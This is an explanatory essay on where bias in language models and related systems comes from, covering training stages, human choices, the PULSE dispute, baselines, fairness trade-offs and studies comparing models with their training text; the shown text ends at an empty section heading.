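# Training-data bias, human bias and opacity: why the source of a model's bias is hard to establish, and whether opacity protects biased systems from criticism

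## How a language model is trained and where people enter the process

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a huge collection of writing, most of it from the web, and then adjust it with example answers and ratings until it responds usefully to requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models, and employers have begun to use these models to sort job applications. Bias here means a systematic skew in a model's outputs relative to a stated baseline, whether or not that skew is wrong.

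Suppose an employer asks a model to rank a hundred job applicants, and it keeps placing people from one group near the top even though their qualifications are no better than anyone else's. The bias could come from the internet text the model learned from, which is full of old prejudices. It could also come from the people the developer paid to rate the model's answers, or from the developer's engineers, who decided what to reward and what instructions to give. All three could have contributed, and the ranking alone isn't enough to tell which did.

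Real audits also leave the source of a model's bias open to dispute. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name, and asked for a yes or no on each one instead of a ranking. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, said yes to candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to those with distinctively Black names. An earlier field experiment had measured a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction among human recruiters at 108 large American firms. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or a gap in the opposite direction, of up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo's result fits the view that bias comes from internet text, while the later reversal fits the view that it comes from the people who rate models' answers. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes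 in the later stages of training explain the reversal, but they tested only finished models, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Predicting the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a similar description.

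Training uses the same prediction. The model receives part of a passage that somebody wrote and assigns probabilities to the next token. The training software then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really follows. The penalty is close to zero when that probability is high and grows as it falls. The software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the real token more probable. This process repeats over trillions of tokens, and nobody writes a rule about technicians or nurses at any point.

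Something like a rule can form all the same. Take a toy collection with 100 sentences that begin "The technician said that". In 90 of them the next word is "he" and in 10 it is "she". If the model gives "he" the probability *p* and "she" the rest, its average penalty is

$$L(p) = -0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p).$$

An even split (*p* = 0.5) gives a loss of 0.69. Setting *p* to 0.9 gives 0.33, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text, whatever produced them. Most sentences in real text occur only once, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, but training still pushes it in the same direction.

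Finished models mostly fit this picture. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" for 60 occupations in ten models. "He" was the most likely pronoun for "technician" in eight models and for "plumber" in nine, while most models favoured "she" for "nurse". But the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, favoured "he" even for nurses, a larger model from the same developer favoured "she" for surgeons and firefighters, and Llama 3.1 70B favoured "they" for most of the occupations. Word counts alone can't easily explain all of these results. Other possible explanations include model size, later training and the multiple-choice format of the question.

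*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), a study of 22 models, reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo, among others, used "she" in over 45% of its completions about stereotypically female jobs and "he" in under 4%. It attributes the general pattern to "deep training-data biases". Training data probably explains a good part of the pattern, but counting pronouns in the output of finished models cannot show that.

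### From base model to chat model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or it may add five more questions, because web pages contain both patterns.

Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, the version most people use. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure assigns rewards, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

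The stages of training use very different amounts of data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them unusually easy to study. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens for post-training the same family, less than one per cent of that amount. One influential view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches format and style. Small stages can still have large effects. When Laubrock added 2,000 labelled examples to a model's fine-tuning data, the model got better at judging whether a human or an AI had written a newspaper article, but its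 judgements about chat messages reversed.

Many developers now add a phase called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as anything between pretraining and post-training, but notes that the term has no standard definition. Olmo 3's midtraining covers 100 billion tokens, much of it synthetic question-and-answer pairs, instructions and worked reasoning. The resulting "base model" has therefore already seen a good deal of text that the developers chose or generated for a purpose, so it doesn't simply reflect the web.

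### Where people come in

Human choices shape the result at seven points or so. Olmo 3 supplies many of the examples, because its developers wrote their choices down.

1. People write the text. Web pages make up 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, academic documents about 14% and computer code about 7%. Wikipedia, together with its sister project Wikibooks, comes to 0.04%.

2. Developers select and filter it. The Olmo team started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and removed 84.6% of them with rules about spam, adult content, length, repetition and language. Only English survived. After removing duplicates, the team scored the remaining pages for quality with a classifier, a small sorting program. It had trained that classifier on examples of its own choosing, among them plain-language answers from a Reddit forum and logs of chatbot conversations. Pages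 with the best scores could appear up to seven times in the final mix. None of these decisions is about gender or race, yet each one changes whose writing counts and how much.

3. People write example answers for fine-tuning. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists users, human trainers and researchers among the company's sources of training information. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, point out that such answers often involve reasoning and decisions, and so could carry the writers' habits of judgement into the model.

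4. People rate answers. A rater who finds a confident tone convincing will reward confidence, whether or not the guidelines mention it. OpenAI describes post-training as the step that serves to "incorporate human choice into the model".

5. Developers choose the objective, meaning what counts as success. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a mathematics answer earns 1 or 0 from a program that checks it against the solution, while an open-ended chat answer earns a score for "quality" between 0 and 1. The team also ran informal "vibe-test" questions to help decide which version of the model to keep.

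6. Someone writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, it told the model to act as a hiring manager and to answer with one word. They also set the model to give its likeliest answer every time. With a setting like that, a 90% preference for "he" in the toy example becomes "he" in every single sentence.

7. People judge the output, and their method affects what they find. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran with applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. None of the 36 comparisons they had planned held up after statistical correction, and switching between rating the applicants and ranking them moved the results about as much as the names did.

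At the third and fourth points, other models now often take the place of people. The example answers for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 came largely from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For preference training, the team paired an answer from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family with one from a much smaller Qwen model, and treated the large model's answer as the better one without having a human rater compare them. The same large Qwen model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, also scored the open-ended chat answers during reinforcement learning.

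People still influence a model trained on another model's answers, but indirectly. The preferences of Alibaba's staff and raters may have shaped Qwen, and through Qwen's answers they may have reached Olmo, a model from Seattle. The Olmo team seems to have had a similar worry, because it filtered out reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values", though people also had to judge what that filter should remove.

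### Terms for the skew and its sources

Training-data bias is a skew that a model learns from its training data. Human bias is a systematic skew in people's judgements or choices, whether they write the text, select it, rate answers, design the system or judge its output. The two overlap when, for example, writers keep calling technicians "he" out of prejudice and a model picks up the pattern from their text.

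Measuring a skew requires a baseline. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) defines an unbiased model as one that would produce the masculine and the feminine pronoun with equal probability. Other researchers compare a model with its training text, real-world statistics, or the behavior of human decision-makers, and they can disagree about which comparison matters.

The usual unit is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities:

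$$\ln\frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})}.$$

A value of 0 means no preference, +1 means that "he" is about 2.7 times as likely as "she", and −1 means the reverse. The technician model, at 90% to 10%, scores +2.2. If 75% of technicians in the country are men, which corresponds to +1.1, the model's skew is +2.2 relative to equal treatment, +1.1 relative to the workforce, and 0 relative to the text it learned from.

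Itzhak and colleagues distinguish latent from observed bias. Latent bias is a tendency stored in the model, which they tie to pretraining, and observed bias is the part of it that a given test brings out. In one prompt, they ask the model what share of a budget to allocate. In another, they first ask whether it intends to allocate more than 74%, then repeat the original question. If the irrelevant number raises the answers, the difference between the two sets of answers measures the observed bias. A test that finds no bias may simply have failed to bring out the latent tendency. Similarly, in the authorship judgements that Laubrock studied, simple classifiers could use the models' internal activity to tell human from AI text well, but the models could not do so in their own answers.

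### Three kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it works. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three reasons for opacity. A company or government may keep the system secret. The system may be open to inspection, but most people lack the training to read code and statistics. Or even experts with full access may be unable to follow it, because a machine-learning system of useful size reaches its results through too many interacting numbers for anyone to turn them into a chain of reasons.

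The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Disclosure ends secrecy, and an expert can help a layperson, but neither does much about workings that no one can read. Olmo 3's developers, for example, have published practically everything about it, yet a rejected job applicant could still make nothing of it. Specialists can record and replace every internal state of such a model. They know the arithmetic and can watch the behaviour, but, as Trinley and colleagues note, they mostly lack an account of how the arithmetic produces the behaviour. For the narrow task of choosing a pronoun, however, the same researchers found that a mixture of three mechanisms, one of which was the occupational stereotype, could account for at least 91% of what their models did.

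An applicant whom a model has ranked low may ask whether the bias comes from the training text, from choices people made later, or from both. The applicant may also ask whether the system's opacity protects that bias from criticism, or whether people can fairly object to a skew they can measure but not explain.

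## Why the sources cannot simply be added up, and why bias claims are disputed

People wrote the training text, and other people chose which of it to use, so the text and people are not separate sources of bias. If a quality filter like Olmo 3's skews the model, the skew comes from both the data and the developers' choices. An applicant who asks whether a bias came from the text or from people assumes that the two are separate, and much of the debate rests on the same assumption. *Biased Programmers?* (2020) describes one theory of algorithmic bias that blames biased training data and another that blames biased programmers, and concludes that both probably contribute.

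### The dispute over PULSE

The best-known dispute about this followed the release in June 2020 of a free online demonstration of PULSE, a Duke University program that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. PULSE searches the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that, when shrunk, matches the blurred photograph. Many different faces would match equally well, so PULSE can't recover the lost detail. A Twitter user gave it a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man.

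Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented that machine learning (ML) systems "are biased when data is biased". StyleGAN had learned from Flickr photographs of mostly white people, and LeCun wrote that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied in a tweet kept by the AI Incident Database: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She pointed LeCun to a tutorial in which, VentureBeat reported, she had argued that fairness is about society as well as data sets and mathematics.

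LeCun replied that he had never meant data was the *only* cause. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reproduces his list of five causes: the data, the features (the properties of the input that a system uses), the model's architecture, its objective and the way people deploy it. He still held that PULSE's bias came from its data. In his view, modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs, which leaves data as the main source of everyday bias. Gebru stopped replying, and much of the later discussion was about LeCun's tone.

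A good deal of evidence supports LeCun's view of PULSE itself. The developers' paper, *PULSE* (2020), considers three explanations for the bias: StyleGAN might rarely generate faces of people of colour, it might generate them only in regions that PULSE had to avoid to keep its pictures realistic, or PULSE's search might miss them. The developers found that StyleGAN generated white faces much more often, and they cited a count in which 72.6% of its faces were white. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that when the developers trained the system on more diverse photographs, its accuracy with respect to race was between 79% and 90%.

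But the search mattered too. The Verge reported in *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white* (2020) that the artist Mario Klingemann got more non-white faces from the same blurred image of Obama and the same StyleGAN by starting the search from different random points. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024) compared several methods trained on the same skewed set of photographs. The methods lightened the skin of Black people, and the effect looked strongest in PULSE and two other methods not designed with fairness in mind.

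Better data reduced the skew, and so did a better search, so people who blame the data and people who blame the algorithm can each point to a repair that helped. The repairs are also hard to classify as changes to the data or to the algorithm. LeCun suggested showing the network equal numbers of examples from each category during training, and another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, objected that this was itself an algorithmic choice.

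### Where a bias sits and who answers for it

The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, thinks that the division into biased data, biased people and biased algorithms confuses where in the system the bias occurs with who, if anyone, is responsible for it. PULSE's bias may well be in StyleGAN's training photographs, but we couldn't conclude from this that the people who collected them were careless. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that the developers had been negligent in not testing PULSE on people of colour, a criticism that applies whichever part of the system caused the skew.

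Stinson also gives a case in which nothing was wrong with the data. In 2020 school boards in the Toronto area used alphabetical order to assign pupils to online classes, and then couldn't hire enough teachers in time. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons to start. The list of names was accurate, so correcting the data could not have prevented the delay. The same rule would have been harmless for queues at a conference desk.

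The same can happen with artificial data. A common method called k-means sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by minimising the total distance from the points to their cluster centres. If the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, and k-means is set to find two clusters, both centres can end up inside the large group because that minimises the total distance. The small group is then far from either centre. A modified objective gives each group its own centre. The skew here depends on the choice to minimise total distance, a choice most programmers would hardly notice making.

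Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google, disputed the wider belief behind LeCun's first tweet. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021), she argues that a model does more than reflect the bias in its data, because some designs make that bias worse than others do. Her evidence comes from her own experiments with pruning. Developers often prune a model, deleting most of its weights, so that it fits on a phone. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, found that pruning hardly changes overall accuracy but concentrates the new errors on a small set of unusual examples. In one of their experiments, reported in *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), removing 95% of the weights from a model that identified blond hair in photographs of celebrities raised its false positive rate by 49.54% for men and by 6.32% for everyone else.

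Pruning probably hurt blond men because the photographs contained so few of them, which supports the data explanation. Hooker and colleagues themselves link the damage to under-represented features. But the photographs were the same before and after pruning, so they can't explain the increase in bias alone. The pruning method also matters. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) found that models with up to 90% of their weights removed may show no added bias if developers prune and retrain them in a suitable way.

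The disagreement matters for correcting bias. Hooker's essay points out that rebalancing the data requires developers to know in advance which characteristics will cause trouble, and to have labels for those characteristics and all their proxies. *Bias in the Machine?* adds that developers rarely have either. The trillions of tokens used to train a language model have no such labels, so changing the model's design may be easier even where the text causes most of the problem.

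Human prejudice in the data can also lead a model to favour the group the prejudice was against. Suppose a manager dislikes hiring women and takes them only when they interview far better than the men. The company has performance records only for people it hired, and no record of the interviews. A model trained on these records predicts that women will perform better than men with the same CV, and so it favours women. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) proves that under such conditions, the more biased the decision-maker is against a group, the more the resulting model favours it. The result requires three conditions: outcomes are known only for those selected, the decision-maker acts on dislike, and the decision-maker had information that the model lacks. Without all three, the model may inherit the prejudice, as is usually feared. Still, knowing which group a model favours is not enough to identify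 which group the prejudice behind it was against.

### When causes interact

During the PULSE debate, the researcher Maxim Raginsky complained that his colleagues treat learning as an interaction of architecture, data, training method and objective, but forget this when the subject is bias. In an interaction, the effect of one cause depends on another, so it is impossible to divide up the blame.

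A developer can train a model on text A or text B, then tune it by method X or method Y. A test measures how often the model gives a stereotyped answer, and a score of 50 means no preference.

| | Tuning X | Tuning Y |
|---|---|---|
| Text A | 60 | 50 |
| Text B | 50 | 50 |

The developer releases the model made from text A and tuning X, which scores 60, a skew of ten points. Replacing text A with B lowers the score to 50, so the text seems to account for all ten points. Keeping text A but replacing tuning X with Y also lowers the score to 50, so the tuning seems to account for all ten as well. Adding the two contributions gives twenty points, twice the actual skew.

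Adding the causes one at a time doesn't settle how much each contributed, because the answer depends on the order. Starting from B and Y, which score 50, changing the text first has no effect and changing the tuning then adds ten points, so the whole increase is attributed to the tuning. In the opposite order, it is attributed to the text. A method called the Shapley value averages the two orders and assigns five points to each cause, but this is a rule for dividing the points fairly rather than a finding about the model. A unique division exists only when the effects add. If A with Y had scored 54 and B with X had scored 56, the text would have contributed four points and the tuning six in either order.

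The setting that always picks the most likely word has a similar effect. It raises a 60% preference for "he" by 40 percentage points, but a 90% preference by only 10. So how much bias the setting adds depends on what the model learned.

Biologists have debated the same problem for decades as nature versus nurture. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) notes wide agreement that it makes no sense to credit a single organism's trait to either genes or environment in particular. Whether one of them accounts for more of the *variation* across a population is a different question. One may, but the answer depends on the population. Text A would raise scores by nine points on average if 90% of developers used tuning X, but by only one point if 10% did, even though the text itself was the same.

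Questions about what would have happened under different choices have answers. Using text B instead of A would have prevented the skew, and so would using tuning Y instead of X. Whoever chose A and whoever chose X could each have avoided it, and neither is excused because the other could have too. But finding this out requires training experiments to fill in all four cells of the table. An outsider who tests the released model sees only the 60.

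### What the skew is measured against

Even a full table wouldn't settle every dispute, because people disagree about the number that counts as unbiased. Suppose a model writes "she" for nurses 90% of the time. Its training text did so 90% of the time too, 87% of the country's nurses are women, and a critic thinks the model should use "she" and "he" equally often. (These figures are also invented.)

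| Baseline | Share of "she" | Skew of the model | Complaint that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 90% | 0 | None about training, though the text may be at fault |
| Workforce | 87% | +3 points | The model slightly overstates how many nurses are women |
| Equal treatment | 50% | +40 points | The model ties the job to one gender |

The three people using these baselines agree on every fact, but no single figure would satisfy all of them. Lowering the model's figure to 87% would satisfy the one who cares about the workforce, but the critic would still see a skew of 37 points. Lowering it to 50% would satisfy the critic, but the model would then understate the share of women in nursing by 37 points.

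The choice of baseline also changes the claim about causes. Comparing the model with its text tests whether training added anything. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* uses this baseline, defining amplification as predicting something for a subgroup at a different rate than the training data would lead one to expect. By that standard the nursing model amplifies nothing. Comparing the text with the workforce examines the writers and the people who selected their work. The three-point gap there could reflect prejudice, old books from a time when fewer men were nurses, or a filter that happened to keep more of one kind of page. The critic who wants 50% doesn't need to explain where the model's figure came from. A developer who answers that critic with "the model only reflects its data" still hasn't given a reason to keep the 90% figure.

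Some of these skews are harmless. *AI biases as asymmetries* treats a bias as an asymmetry, and one of its categories is "inequality bias (without unfairness)". Its example is hospital data on patients' health conditions. Others object to the idea of a neutral default. *Five views on the foundations of data science*, discussing the work of the researcher Abeba Birhane, counts simply modelling the patterns in the data as a choice that reflects values, just as trying to remove those patterns is.

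Whether a model should reflect a real difference between groups probably depends more on the model's purpose than on any general rule. A program that estimates a hospital's staffing needs should take into account that most nurses are women. But if a program that translates sentences about individual nurses from a language without gendered pronouns always wrote "she", it would be right 87% of the time and wrong about every male nurse.

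### Fairness measures that conflict

A further dispute arises when a model makes predictions about real people, because several reasonable definitions of fairness can contradict one another. Take a model that flags job applicants who are likely to quit within a year. Four quantities describe how well it does for a group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who really would quit.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who really would quit.
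- TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of quitters whom the model flags.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who would have stayed but whom the model flags anyway.

Any three of them fix the fourth:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}.$$

Now suppose the model has a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.8 for two groups of 1,000 applicants each, but half of the first group would quit and only a fifth of the second. In the first group, the model flags 400 of the 500 quitters. Since 80% of its flags are correct, it must have flagged 500 people in total, including 100 of the 500 stayers, or 20%. In the second group, it flags 160 of the 200 quitters and 200 people in total, so it wrongly flags 40 of the 800 stayers, or 5%.

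A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model finds quitters equally well in both, yet a loyal worker from the first group is four times as likely to lose the job to a false alarm. The employer can make the false-positive rates equal only by giving up at least one of the other two equalities. Raising the second group's rate to 20% while still catching 80% of its quitters would cut the PPV there to 0.5, so half of that group's flags would be wrong. Lowering the first group's rate to 5% while keeping the PPV at 0.8 would mean catching only 20% of its quitters.

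Chouldechova (2016) derived the formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* while examining COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general result for scores between 0 and 1, using three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that about 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 quit, and likewise for every other score. The second requires that quitters have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for stayers.

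The proof is short. Call the stayers' average score *x* and the quitters' average *y*. If the scores are calibrated, the average over a whole group equals its base rate, so

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

With a base rate of 50%, *x* has to equal 1 − *y*. With a base rate of 20%, it has to equal a quarter of 1 − *y*. Both equations can hold only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the model predicts everyone perfectly. Otherwise, all three conditions can be met only if the groups have the same base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to meeting all three requires being close to one of these two cases.

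This conflict can arise without anyone being prejudiced, and it would also arise if a careful human manager made the predictions. So a critic can find a real disparity, and a developer can truthfully reply that the tool is calibrated, without either having learned anything about the training data or the programmers.

The theorem doesn't prove anyone blameless either, because it takes the base rates as given. If women in the company's records quit more often because their managers treated them badly, the higher base rate itself results from human bias, and that bias carries through to the results. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The conflict doesn't affect audits like the one by Gao and colleagues, because invented candidates have no real outcomes for a prediction to get wrong.

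### Tracing a gap by causal path

Causal methods try to go beyond comparing rates and explain *how* a difference between groups arises. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) provides a simplified diagram for this, called the standard fairness model. The diagram contains a protected attribute such as race, an outcome, mediators and confounders. Mediators, such as education and income, lie on the path from race to the outcome. Confounders, such as age, differ between the groups but are not caused by race. A gap in the outcome then has a direct part, an indirect part that runs through the mediators, and a spurious part that comes from the confounders.

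Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extended this to language models in May 2026. An ordinary prediction program receives real people's data and supplies only the outcome. A language model asked for a story about a person can make up the education, the income and the outcome as well, so a stereotype can enter at several places. Plečko compares a real survey with versions in which the model takes over step by step:

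1. The survey supplies everything.
2. The model supplies only the outcome.
3. The model supplies the mediators and the outcome.
4. The model supplies everything, including race, age and sex.

To work out the effects in each version, Plečko multiplies three probabilities and adds up the products over every combination of confounders and mediators:

$$\sum_{c}\sum_{m}\Pr(c \mid a_1)\,\Pr(m \mid a_2, c)\,\Pr(y \mid a_3, c, m).$$

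Here *a* is the protected attribute, *c* the confounders, *m* the mediators and *y* the outcome. Each probability can come from the survey or the model, and each can use a different value of *a*. For example, changing race only in the last probability isolates its direct effect, because education, income and age stay as they were.

Plečko applied the method to ten models and three large American surveys, with 8,192 people sampled from each. In one survey, the direct effect of race made Black and Hispanic people 3.8 percentage points less likely than White people to use marijuana monthly. When Google's Gemma 3 27B supplied education, income and marijuana use, the direct effect made them 4.3 points more likely. Comparing only overall rates could have missed where this reversal happened, because effects along different paths can cancel out. Of the effects that disadvantage the protected group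 in reality, each model reversed between 7% and 44% and exaggerated between 15% and 44%.

These results hold only if the person who drew the diagram got it right and no unrecorded factor, such as neighbourhood, affects both income and marijuana use. *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2018) warns that leaving out such factors can make estimates like these wrong, and that it is hard to test whether any have been left out. The method also requires a model that accepts any combination of facts about a person, and it doesn't cover reasoning from effects back to causes, such as guessing someone's sex from their salary.

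The parts add up to the total gap between the model and the survey, but only because Plečko replaces the survey's information in one fixed order: the outcome, then the mediators, then the rest. Where the steps interact, a different order could change the sizes of the parts, as it did with text A and tuning X. Some other orders are hard to try because they would require a separate statistical model of how real people's education, income and behaviour depend on invented backgrounds.

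The study also compares a finished model with the world. Gemma's reversed stereotype could have come from the text Google used in pretraining or from later tuning, and the causal paths cannot separate the two because they run through race, income and age. Plečko checked whether models from the same developer resemble one another, which might have indicated the influence of shared data and methods. They were no more alike than models paired at random, though Plečko could not calculate how likely the test was to detect a resemblance if there was one.

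## Studies that compare a model with the text it learned from

When a model's training text is available, researchers can check whether a skew in the output was already in the text. They measure an association in the text, such as how often "she" rather than "he" appears near "nurse", and compare it with the same association in the model. Suppose women account for 20%, 40% and 60% of the mentions of three jobs in the text, and for 10%, 30% and 50% in the model's output. The correlation is perfect, but women's share is ten percentage points lower in the output for every job. A strong correlation therefore shows that the model reproduces the pattern in its text, but not that the model is only as skewed as the text.

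### Word vectors and the association test

The best-known early study of this kind is *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), which *Science* published the following year. The study examined word vectors, an older technology than chat models. A word vector is a list of numbers, 300 in this case, that a program computes for a word from the words that tend to occur near it. The numbers act as coordinates, so words with similar uses end up close together. The vectors came from GloVe, a ready-made set trained on 840 billion tokens of web text.

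The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a word *w* and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*, the association is the difference between two average cosines:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

The word-embedding association test compares this score across two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and divides by the standard deviation over all of them:

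$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}.$$

Here is a small example with invented cosines, where *A* is a set of career words and *B* a set of family words.

| Name | Closeness to career words | Closeness to family words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.35 | 0.20 | +0.15 |
| Paul | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
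| Amy | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Joan | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

The male names average +0.10 and the female names −0.10, a gap of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four differences is 0.11, so *d* is about 1.8. Its maximum is 2, which it reaches only if all the male names have one score and all the female names another. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, the researcher divides the names into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large. Four names can be divided in only six ways, including the real one, so this example proves little. With eight names on each side, the names can be divided in 12,870 ways.

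Using eight male and eight female names, Caliskan and colleagues found that the vectors linked men with careers and women with family, with an effect size (*d*) of 1.81. People showed the same association, with an effect size of 0.72, on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much faster they sort words when two categories they associate share a key. The effect sizes for linking women with the arts and men with mathematics were 1.06 in the vectors and 0.82 in people. For the arts and science, they were 1.24 and 1.47. The directions agree, but the sizes aren't really comparable, because the "subjects" in the vector test are words. The vectors also reproduced associations that nobody would call a prejudice, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects.

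In a second test, Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly the vectors for 50 occupations were associated with women. They compared the results with the percentage of US workers in each occupation who were women in 2015, and the correlation was 0.90. For names that both men and women have, such as Kelly and Jesse, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

The correlation with employment also makes the source of the bias hard to establish. The vector for "mechanic" may lean male because most mechanics are men, because writers think women make bad mechanics, or both, and the test's single number isn't enough to tell which. Nor does a correlation of 0.90 show that the vectors are accurate, since vectors that doubled every gender gap would correlate with employment just as well. The choice of baseline matters here too.

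Some of the results, such as European-American names being closer to pleasant words than African-American names were, don't reflect any accurate statistic. Caliskan and colleagues describe a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant their words are. It would give a sentence a lower score if an actor's European-American name were replaced with an African-American one. Narayanan's advice, in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, was to "treat biases as part of the language" and decide explicitly which ones a system may act on.

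The match with human results doesn't show where the bias started. Prejudiced writers may have put it into the text, but people may also pick up prejudices from the language around them. Caliskan and colleagues propose that researchers rule out learning from language before they consider more complicated explanations of human prejudice. Their study also used the vectors as a measure of the web text, rather than counting anything in the text directly. They note that methods like GloVe greatly strengthen the signal in simple word counts, so some of the strength of these associations comes from the method.

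### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and Dolma, the public collection of about three trillion tokens from which the model's developers drew its pretraining text. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that named the occupation. They then gave the model openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber" and checked whether the continuations contained only male or only female words. With four sampling settings and two post-trained versions of the model, they generated more than three million texts.

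Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and women's share in Dolma was generally lower than in the American workforce. The base model's output correlated strongly with Dolma, and the wording of the prompt and the sampling setting explained less than 3% of the variation. But women's share was on average 8.5 percentage points lower in the model's output than in Dolma. The gap was 15.7 points in farming, fishing and forestry, while in cleaning jobs women's share was 2.7 points higher in the output.

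Post-training reversed the overall shift. Women appeared 10.5 points more often in the output of the version with supervised fine-tuning than in Dolma, and 27.1 points more often once preference training was added. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this happened because the later data were more balanced. In the fine-tuning examples, 39% of the gendered associations with occupations were female, and in the preference data the favoured answers were less male-skewed than the rejected ones. They may be right, but the base model received unfinished sentences and the other two received questions, so the prompts could explain some of the change.

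A similar explanation did not hold for Olmo 3. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked its 7-billion-parameter version for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating their gender. Supervised fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31, and by the end of post-training the odds were 3.14 times those of the base model. For an occupation where the base model split evenly, the share of women would rise to about 70% after fine-tuning and 76% by the end. Yet female words were only 7.7% more common than male words in the fine-tuning text, which looks too small a difference to explain the shift. Mentions of the 15 occupations in that text leaned male, the opposite direction from the model's change.

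The fine-tuning examples could still have caused the shift in a way that counting gendered words doesn't detect, perhaps through the kind of story they encouraged. Gadhia and colleagues also had to word the prompts differently for the base model. Their result is a reason for caution about the explanation for the older OLMo, where the counts happened to fit it.

### When a model seems more skewed than its data

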